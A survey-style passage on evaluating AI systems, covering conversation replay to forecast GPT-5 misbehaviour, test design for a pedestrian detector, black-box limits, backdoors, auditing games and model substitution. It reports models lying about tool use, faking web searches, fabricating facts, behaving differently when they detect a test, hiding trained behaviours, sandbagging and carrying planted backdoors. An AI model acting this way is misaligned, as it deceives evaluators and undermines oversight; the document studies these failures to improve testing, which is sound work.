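The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, fabricated facts and lying about tool use. The sample left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

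Tests are much harder to recognise when they begin with the openings of real conversations. When another copy of GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as real use or evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations. In each of six sets of conventional tests, it labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts as evaluations, often because of obvious format features such as exam-style questions.

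### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past, across nine categories of prohibited content and three changes of model. In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

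Thirteen cases is a small sample. In five of them, replay gave the right prediction and the difficult prompts gave the wrong one, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same method about one time in 16. Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero on the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not predict any change.

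Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The table shows five of the categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
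|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted a threefold increase. For the last three behaviours in the table, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecasts.

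Williams and colleagues tested that assumption across all 20 categories. They scored each forecast with the loss

$$\ell(p) = -\big[q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $q$ the rate in real use. A lower loss is better, and a forecast near zero for something that does happen receives a heavy penalty. Replay had the lower loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of "no change", so it failed to beat this very simple forecast overall. The large gain on lying about tools was almost exactly cancelled by the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

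Replay came closer than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these changes, but the comparison favours replay because the "no change" forecast is wrong by at least that factor in all 11 categories. Nobody can identify these categories before release.

The team also made some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It did not look at the real rates until 21 April, so they could not have influenced the forecasts.

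### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had listed it as a category of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues' automated audit found it when they later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, so replay could have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in these releases, so it is only one example of what the audit can find, and the behaviour was fairly common.

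For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the openings were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay system. The replay system turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect replay system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the software that generated the responses, which differed from the software used for customers. They have since changed it, but they will need forecasts for later models to tell whether the change solves the problem.

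Differences between the old and new conversations mattered less, even though many rates changed more from week to week under one model than between models. The weekly changes were partly due to OpenAI also adjusting the system message. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. With these resources, the simulated sessions' win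 rate against the real ones rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the ideal 50%.

### Replay with public chats

An outside tester has no access to a company's conversations but can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

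For some categories, OpenAI's judge reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that without this reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it was about three times as large. This makes sense, because a judge that sees only the confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

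Old chats are a poor guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents' work as in the rest.

Researchers replayed 10,000 conversation openings from WildChat through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri. The two methods agreed on which model was better aligned in 53 of 55 pairs, even though the WildChat test used everyday chats and the Petri comparison used invented crises.

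Perhaps a model's everyday conduct reflects how it behaves under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance, and much less on the rare, serious failures that its scenarios are designed to provoke. If so, a good overall score would be weak evidence that a model is safe in a crisis. The published results are not enough to settle this, and comparing only Petri's most serious categories would be more informative.

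### Common failures and rare ones

Replay is better than an audit for estimating how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur. Its inputs appear about as often as they do in real use, and anyone with access to the later conversations can check the forecast. An audit score has neither advantage, because the tester chooses the mix of scenarios.

Replay needs a very large number of conversations to measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a replay of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations of real use. Testers could oversample riskier openings and reweight the results, or extrapolate from the worst queries with extreme-value theory, but both approaches start from situations that users have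 already created. Old conversations may give a new model no opportunity to misuse abilities that its predecessor lacked.

In a constructed scenario, a tester can give an agent control of a payment system before any customer does, run the situation a hundred times, and change one detail to see what caused a failure. The resulting failure rate applies only to that scenario. If nobody has used the product yet, there are no real conversations to show how often the scenario will arise.

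## How should a limited number of queries be divided among tests?

A tester can use queries to sample real inputs at random or to search for the worst failures. The same queries seldom serve both purposes, so the tester has to decide how to divide them before starting.

### From a harm to a pass mark

Take a detector that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. A tester could plan the work in six steps:

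1. List the harms. The car could hit someone the detector missed, or brake hard for a shadow. The detector could also miss children more often than adults.
2. State a testable property for each harm. "Detects pedestrians reliably" is too vague. "Marks every pedestrian in full view within 30 metres" is something a person can check.
3. Choose a method that fits the question and the access. "How often does it miss someone?" calls for random sampling. "Can a small change make it miss someone?" calls for a search, which needs fewer queries if the detector returns confidence scores.
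4. Set the pass mark, the number of queries and the stopping rule.
5. Run the tests, but keep some queries back to confirm what they find.
6. Stop when the rule says so, and report every result.

Step 4 has to come before step 5 because a tester can explain away almost any failure afterwards. Suppose the detector misses three people in 3,000 images, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.26% on its miss rate. If the tester then decides that all three were partly hidden and shouldn't count, the bound drops to 0.1%. The exclusion would be legitimate if the tester had written it down beforehand and applied it to every image.

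A test with a pass mark for one type of error also needs one for the opposite type, since a detector that marks pedestrians everywhere never misses a pedestrian. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-weapons alarm whose developers earn their bonus only for detecting attacks. The alarm may go off so often that nobody can use it.

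The simplest stopping rule for an acceptance test is a fixed number of queries. If the plan allows no failures, the tester can also stop at the first failure, because the system can no longer pass.

A search has no natural end, so it needs a different rule. One option is the Good–Turing estimate. The tester sorts the failures found so far by apparent cause and calculates

$$P(\text{next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n},$$

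where $n$ is the number of failures and $n_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once. With 40 failures and four kinds seen once, the chance is about 10%. The estimate assumes random sampling, however. In a directed search, a low value may only mean that the search keeps returning to the same weakness.

### Classes, boundaries and pairs

Without access to the code or the network, a tester can only judge how well the tests cover the possible inputs. As with ordinary software, the tester starts with equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the system should treat alike, and the boundary values between them. For the detector, the classes might be distances of 0–10, 10–20 and 20–30 metres, with extra images just inside and just outside 30 metres.

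Testing a learned model requires more than one image per class. If 29 random images from a class produce no failure, the failure rate in that class is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence. Testing ten classes this way would take 290 queries.

Boundary values are good at exposing mistakes in the ordinary code around a model, such as code that discards any box less than 20 pixels high. They are less useful for testing the model itself. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a model's unacceptable results may be scattered throughout the range of inputs instead of lying at the edges of that range.

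Testing each factor separately also misses failures that need two conditions at once. Suppose ten factors describe a street scene, including light, rain, distance and clothing, and each has four values. The number of complete combinations is

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

In pairwise testing, every pair of values from two different factors has to appear in at least one test. There are far fewer pairs than complete combinations:

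$$\binom{10}{2} \times 4 \times 4 = 45 \times 16 = 720.$$

Each test contains 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720. Thirty random tests would miss about 100 of them.

The general measure is combinatorial coverage, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as the share of valid $t$-way combinations that appear in a set of tests. Pairs are the case where $t = 2$. Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as heavy snow at 30 degrees.

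Full pairwise coverage still leaves large gaps. Thirty tests contain at most 3,600 of the 7,680 possible combinations of three values, so the detector may never be tested on darkness, rain and a black coat together. Each pair of values is also tested only about twice. If the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog at night, it will pass two such tests 64% of the time. The tester also has to reduce continuous factors to a few values, so the tests can miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is at a particular angle between those values.

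Coverage also depends on the tester thinking of the right factors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a related measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, which helps check the list of factors against real use by comparing the combinations in two sets of data. If recent driving records contain 5,000 three-way combinations and 2,000 of those never occur in the tests, the tests lack 40% of the combinations in the records.

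### Do diverse inputs find more faults?

A tester who cannot list all the relevant factors can instead choose inputs that differ from each other as much as possible. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measure this with geometric diversity. They run each image through VGG-16, a public image classifier, which turns it into a list of numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. If $V_S$ is the matrix with one such list per row for a set of images $S$, the diversity of the set is

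$$G(S) = \det\big(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

The score is the squared volume of the shape that the images' feature vectors span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second image's features are instead (0.9, 0.1), close to the first's, the score falls to 0.01. Two identical images score 0. Calculating the score uses no queries because it doesn't run the system under test.

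The researchers compared geometric diversity with several versions of neuron coverage, which measures how thoroughly the tests activate a network's internal units and therefore requires white-box access. They grouped misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They drew 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether the more diverse sets contained more faults. For four combinations of dataset and classifier, the rank correlation between diversity and number of faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. Most correlations for neuron coverage were too weak to distinguish from chance.

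Even a correlation of 0.39 means that diversity accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. A correlation across random test sets also doesn't guarantee that deliberately choosing a diverse set will help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They used 15 methods to choose sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs in 22 classification settings, covering handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps. They also used most of the methods in eight settings where a network predicts a steering angle. The table gives averages for five of the methods.

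| How the inputs were chosen | Errors found, classification | Errors found, steering | Error in estimated accuracy, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.6 | 38.3 | 2.0 points |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 38.3 | 2.2 points |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 66.1 | 13.8 points |
| Uncertainty of the scores (Gini) | 59.1 | – | 35.9 points |
| Distance from the training data | 105.1 | – | 73.1 points |

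Selecting tests by geometric diversity found no more errors, or clusters of errors, than random choice. Selecting them by neuron coverage did much better than random choice on steering but much worse on classification, so neither measure is a dependable guide to faults. This may be because a highly diverse set can consist largely of unusual inputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) makes a similar point about test sets that concentrate on corner cases and leave ordinary ones untested. Diversity measures also have to suit the type of data, as *TopoMap* (2025) notes, so one designed for images does not help with text.

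The last method in the table was the best at finding classification errors, but it requires the training data and the network's internal activations. The Gini method needs only the confidence scores. It calculates

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the score for label $c$, and picks the inputs with the highest values. An input with two labels at 0.5 each gets 0.5, while one with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 gets about 0.02. A black-box tester can use this method, but it takes one query to score each candidate. It therefore reduces the work of labelling images by hand, not the number of queries.

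The right-hand column shows why the tester has to separate searching for errors from estimating accuracy. A set chosen for its uncertain inputs contains many that the model gets wrong, so the accuracy measured on it was off by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 2 for random sets.

### A plan for 20,000 queries

Suppose the tester of the pedestrian detector can afford 20,000 queries. Each query is one image, together with the boxes and confidence scores that the detector returns. One reasonable split is:

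| Test | Queries | How the tester uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Operational sampling | 3,000 | One image from each of 3,000 real encounters |
| Perturbation search | 6,000 | 60 altered versions of each of 100 images |
| Group comparisons | 4,000 | 1,000 images of each of four groups of people |
| Scenario search | 5,000 | 100 simulated runs of 50 images |
| Reserve | 2,000 | Confirming what the other tests find |

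**Operational sampling.** The tester draws images at random from recorded drives, taking only one per encounter because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the detector misses nobody in 3,000 images, its miss rate in such images is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single miss raises the bound to 0.16%, so the detector would fail if the pass mark were 0.1%.

Using all 20,000 queries on random images would lower the bound to 0.015%. But if a dangerous situation occurs in one image out of 100,000, those queries would have an 82% chance of not including it. In a search, the tester can create that situation on purpose.

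**Perturbation search.** The tester looks for a small patch, blur or change of brightness that makes the detector miss a pedestrian it had found. If the search succeeds on 12 of the 100 images, the tester can be 95% confident that at least about 7% of all such images have a harmful perturbation within the chosen limits. If the search never succeeds, the result supports only the much weaker claim that this search, with 60 queries per image, would succeed on at most 3% of images, and a better search might succeed on many more.

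**Group comparisons.** The four groups could be adults and children with lighter and darker skin. At a miss rate near 0.1% on ordinary images, a group of 1,000 would have only about one miss, which is too few to compare. The tester could instead use harder images, with people who are far away or partly hidden, on which the detector misses about 5%. Comparing two groups of 1,000 then gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. With a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons among four groups, a gap has to exceed about 2.6 points to be evidence of a difference. The test can't rule out a smaller gap or show that the same gap exists in easy images. The tester also has to match the groups for distance and lighting, because differences between the scenes could otherwise cause a gap.

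In scenario search, a simulated run of five seconds at ten images per second uses 50 queries, so 5,000 queries allow only 100 runs. The tester could use about the first 30 to cover all 720 pairs of conditions, and the rest to try variations of the most dangerous runs. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes a way to test agents trained by reinforcement learning with fewer runs. It combines varied starting conditions with a surrogate model that estimates how likely each one is to cause a failure before it is simulated. Any failure found is a counterexample to check on a test track, but 100 runs without a failure do not give a failure rate for real roads.

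The tester can hold 2,000 queries in reserve. If one group appears to do worst, the tester can send 1,000 new images of that group to see whether the gap persists. The other 1,000 queries can go to variations of the failures from the two searches, to help find what caused those failures.

The split depends on the pass mark and the possible harms. If a miss rate of 1% were acceptable, 299 operational images without a miss would be enough, leaving about 2,700 queries for the searches. For a stationary camera that only counts passers-by, the tester could drop the scenario search and use more queries to compare groups.

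### Retesting after an update

Retraining can repair one weakness and create another, so results for the old version cannot be relied on for the new one. A sensible first step is to rerun every known failure, which takes few queries. The tester can then send a fixed set of images to both versions and examine those on which they disagree. A new acceptance test comes last because its 3,000 queries would be wasted on a version that had already failed the smaller checks.

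The acceptance test needs images that the developers have not used for tuning. Suppose a detector misses people in 30 of 3,000 images, and the engineers add those 30 images to its training data. The new version may then get all 3,000 right. But it may have learned those 30 images, so this result does not bound its miss rate at 0.1%, as it would with fresh images. If the true miss rate is still close to 1%, the detector would miss people in about 30 of 3,000 fresh images.

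Fresh images do not solve the problem of repeated attempts. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 images without a miss. If developers submit ten equally poor versions, each to its own fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The tester can correct for repeated attempts by deciding in advance how many to allow. If ten are allowed, each has to meet a 99.5% confidence level instead of 95%, which takes about 5,300 clean images per attempt.

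The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires separate data for training, for the developers' own tests, and for verification by a separate team. The Department of Defense describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the training dataset for testing, and suggests dividing that portion so that outside testers have their own share.

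### What official guidance provides

International standards bodies have published two documents on testing AI systems. One is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering* (2020), which covers five black-box methods: combinatorial testing, metamorphic testing, back-to-back testing (another name for differential testing), A/B testing (a statistical comparison of two systems) and exploratory testing (in which testers design new tests as they go). The report gives guidelines, not requirements. ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

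ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), technical specification TS 42119-2, came out a month later. It contains both requirements and guidance, and explains how to apply the general software testing standards to AI. Testers first identify a system's risks, then use them to select suitable techniques. The specification also discusses coverage measures and includes an example risk assessment. Other parts of the series deal with red teaming and generative language systems.

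The Department of Defense guidebook is the most useful of these documents for deciding how to divide queries among tests. It advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods. Conventional experimental designs may be adequate for the average, but they assume that a system behaves smoothly between the tested points, so they can miss the worst cases. To find those, the guidebook recommends red teaming in which each result determines the next test. When testers can query the model only through the product that contains it, the guidebook tells them to include tests for typical failures, such as sensitivity to small changes and unwanted bias. However, it reports that no procedures or standards for formally validating machine-learning models had yet been published under the department's policy.

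JSP 936 mainly states what a project has to demonstrate. Its first part requires testing to cover the full range of intended operating conditions, including boundaries and realistic edge cases, and to show that the system behaves safely outside that range. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. Projects should also define their own measures of acceptable performance and provide evidence of coverage. Practical advice on meeting these requirements belongs in a separate second part.

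*Statement 26* of the Australian government's AI standard suggests repeating a test case and setting a threshold for the results when a system's output varies. It also recommends combinatorial testing when testers can't try every combination.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. Article 9 requires developers to test such systems before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but they must choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Cars fall mainly under separate EU vehicle-approval rules, so these duties would not apply directly to the pedestrian detector.

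Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers need to check which date is in force for their product before scheduling acceptance tests.

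## What can black-box testing not establish, and what would more access add?

The simplest limit on black-box testing is the one that already applied to clean test records, which cover only the mix of inputs in the tests. If a failure needs a condition that is present in a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, then $m$ random tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The probability that testing misses a failure does not depend on how common the condition that triggers it is in real use. Suppose driving software fails whenever snow hides the lane markings, and one test scene in 10,000 shows such a road. A tester who runs 1,000 scenes has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, even though a customer in the mountains may encounter such roads in 30% of scenes.

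The limit matters most for conditions that nobody has thought of, because a tester who thinks of a condition, such as snow, can add more of it to the tests.

### Three theorems and their assumptions

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how accurately any tester could estimate a model's failure rate in real use. A passive tester draws random inputs from the test distribution. Take two models that differ only on snowy roads, where one always fails and the other never does. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the tester gets the same results from both and has to give both the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that the expected error for one of the two models is at least

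$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of real inputs with the condition and $L$ is the amount by which the condition changes the average loss. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $L = 1$, this comes to 6.8 percentage points.

An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers and could search for snow. To rule this out, Srivastava scatters the failures over all possible inputs by a rule that looks random, so that no answer helps the tester locate a failure. Then $m$ queries find a failure with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, whatever the tester's strategy. But Srivastava acknowledges that failures scattered this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests. The guaranteed error shrinks to $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or about 0.002 percentage points in the example. This theorem therefore does not show that a good red team would miss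 a common danger.

Srivastava's method for making failures common in use but impossible to find in tests depends on a secret held by a saboteur. The model fails only on inputs that carry a valid code, and only someone with the secret can produce valid codes in a feasible amount of time. The saboteur then adds a valid code to every input in real use. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the tester having no way to work out which codes are valid, and it does not cover accidental failures.

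Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like the constructed ones. When an ordinary model fails on one input, it tends to fail on similar inputs too, which is why the searches for harmful perturbations and discriminatory inputs work. A model that recognises tests is closer to the constructed models, because the condition "this does not look like a test" is rare in tests and normal in use. But a tester can try to produce that condition without knowing any secret.

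Srivastava also proposes a white-box remedy, a probe that reads from inside the model whether the dangerous condition is present. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent. To estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many from the test distribution. The tester also needs known examples of the condition to measure the probe's accuracy. The remedy works because of the sample from real use, but a tester who has random inputs from real use no longer has the original problem. Running the model on 738 of them and judging the outputs gives the same precision without access to the weights.

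### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier could then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

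"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can alter any classifier so that someone with a secret key can change its output on any input by perturbing that input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with only query access cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Its held-out accuracy would therefore look normal, and a search for harmful perturbations would find nothing unusual.

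Even a tester with full access to the weights and training data can miss a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two specific training methods, one of them for simple networks with a single hidden layer, but not for the way developers train large language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that some attackers cannot achieve this secrecy. An attacker who installs a backdoor only through the labels of training examples must teach the model the hidden rule through those examples. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. This helps only a defender who already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and it does not help anyone find out whether a backdoor exists.

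### Two models with the same test results

Even without sabotage, two models can pass the same tests for different reasons. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares a model that follows its safety rules everywhere with one that follows them only when it detects signs of a test. If the two behave identically in every tested conversation, any score based on those conversations will be the same for both.

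The theorem assumes that two such models exist, so it nearly restates its assumptions. Santos-Grueiro describes it as "not intended as a universal impossibility result", and also demonstrates that such a model is easy to make. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small Llama model complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

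A second result in the paper is more useful to testers. Let $I$ be the information, in natural units, that the available cues give a model about whether it is in a test. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If the cues let a model guess correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, $I$ is about 0.02. The model's rate of misbehaviour can then differ by at most 20 percentage points. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time, the limit is about 62 points.

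Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence beyond inputs and outputs. But the bound also implies that black-box testers can improve their tests by removing the cues. Replaying real conversations does this well, though only for situations that users have already been in.

### The dispute over audit access

Casper and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A tester who can query only the finished product cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying fault. Gradient-based attacks, which require access to the model's internals, are also more efficient than black-box ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running gradient-based attacks on open models and trying the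 results on the closed ones.

They also give an example of evidence that queries cannot provide. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of it. An auditor who can see the model's activations can also check whether they encode the user's politics. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the activations, that would be much stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on them. In practice, though, an auditor can only report that the classifiers tried so far have failed.

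*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* sets out the case for black-box audits. They measure the system that people will actually use, whereas the training data, code and architecture only suggest how it will behave. They also don't require the company to reveal trade secrets. An auditor can use the same test on several companies' models, and again after a company changes its architecture.

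The results of black-box audits are not guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, although the paper says they are. It contrasts AI systems with hiring managers, who can hide their preferences from an auditor. But a model that recognises tests may also behave differently when audited, and a company can give auditors a different model from the one it deploys.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concedes that outside tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and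 the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have asked about the weighting much earlier.

### Which tools find a hidden behaviour?

Auditing games test these arguments. Researchers train a secret behaviour into a model, and auditors try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and others, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective of reward hacking. Such games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

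In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

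| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that starts the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned the results. Without a helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. The techniques are black-box, but they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows.

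The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had received the same training against confession but had learned their behaviour from example conversations. With stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Two of the tools, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into words or readable features, provided little benefit for any type of model.

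Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because regulation-related features prompted it to ask about the subject. But two black-box helpers succeeded in 15. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent find it. The helper that had the model write the user's message succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

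An auditor can ignore an extra tool, so the lower success rates reflect how this agent used the tools. Honesty steering, for example, often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might do better. The study also gives little reason for confidence in black-box testing. For models trained on example conversations and strongly trained against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours instilled through such narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

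### A model that hides its abilities

Sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test, is especially hard to detect from the outside because an ability that never appears in an answer cannot be observed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones.

The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

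The auditors were then allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored every sandbagger's full performance. But it also improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning access was therefore much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The game involved only one team of auditors, and the models were built to fool them, so the results cannot establish how often such methods would fail on models not trained to sandbag.

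### Is it still the same model?

Black-box testers also have to assume that their queries reach the model they mean to test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* points out that a provider might advertise a large model and answer with a smaller one, intentionally or not.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to leading models, whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (addresses that accept queries for a named model) from three of the resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which uses a model's answers to selected queries to identify it. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint does not prove which model answered, and unstable service can also lower a score. Still, a safety test run through such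 a reseller may measure a different model from the one the tester meant to test. Reselling also breaches the developers' terms of use, and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its service from unsupported countries.

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some queries to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL (2026)*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs 200 queries and costs less than 16 cents in fees. The tester runs the advertised model locally, measures how unlikely each answer would be from that model, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that remain very unusual. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. But under ordinary user settings, it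 almost never detected one older version of the same model, even when that version wrote a quarter of the answers. The test also can't be used on closed models, because the tester needs the advertised model's weights.

An official service can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs (2025)* notes that providers may alter a model to block a new attack, or change the software that runs it, even when the version name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs (2026)* also lists system-prompt edits and compression. To check for such changes, a tester can send the same small set of queries before and after a test and compare the distributions of answers.

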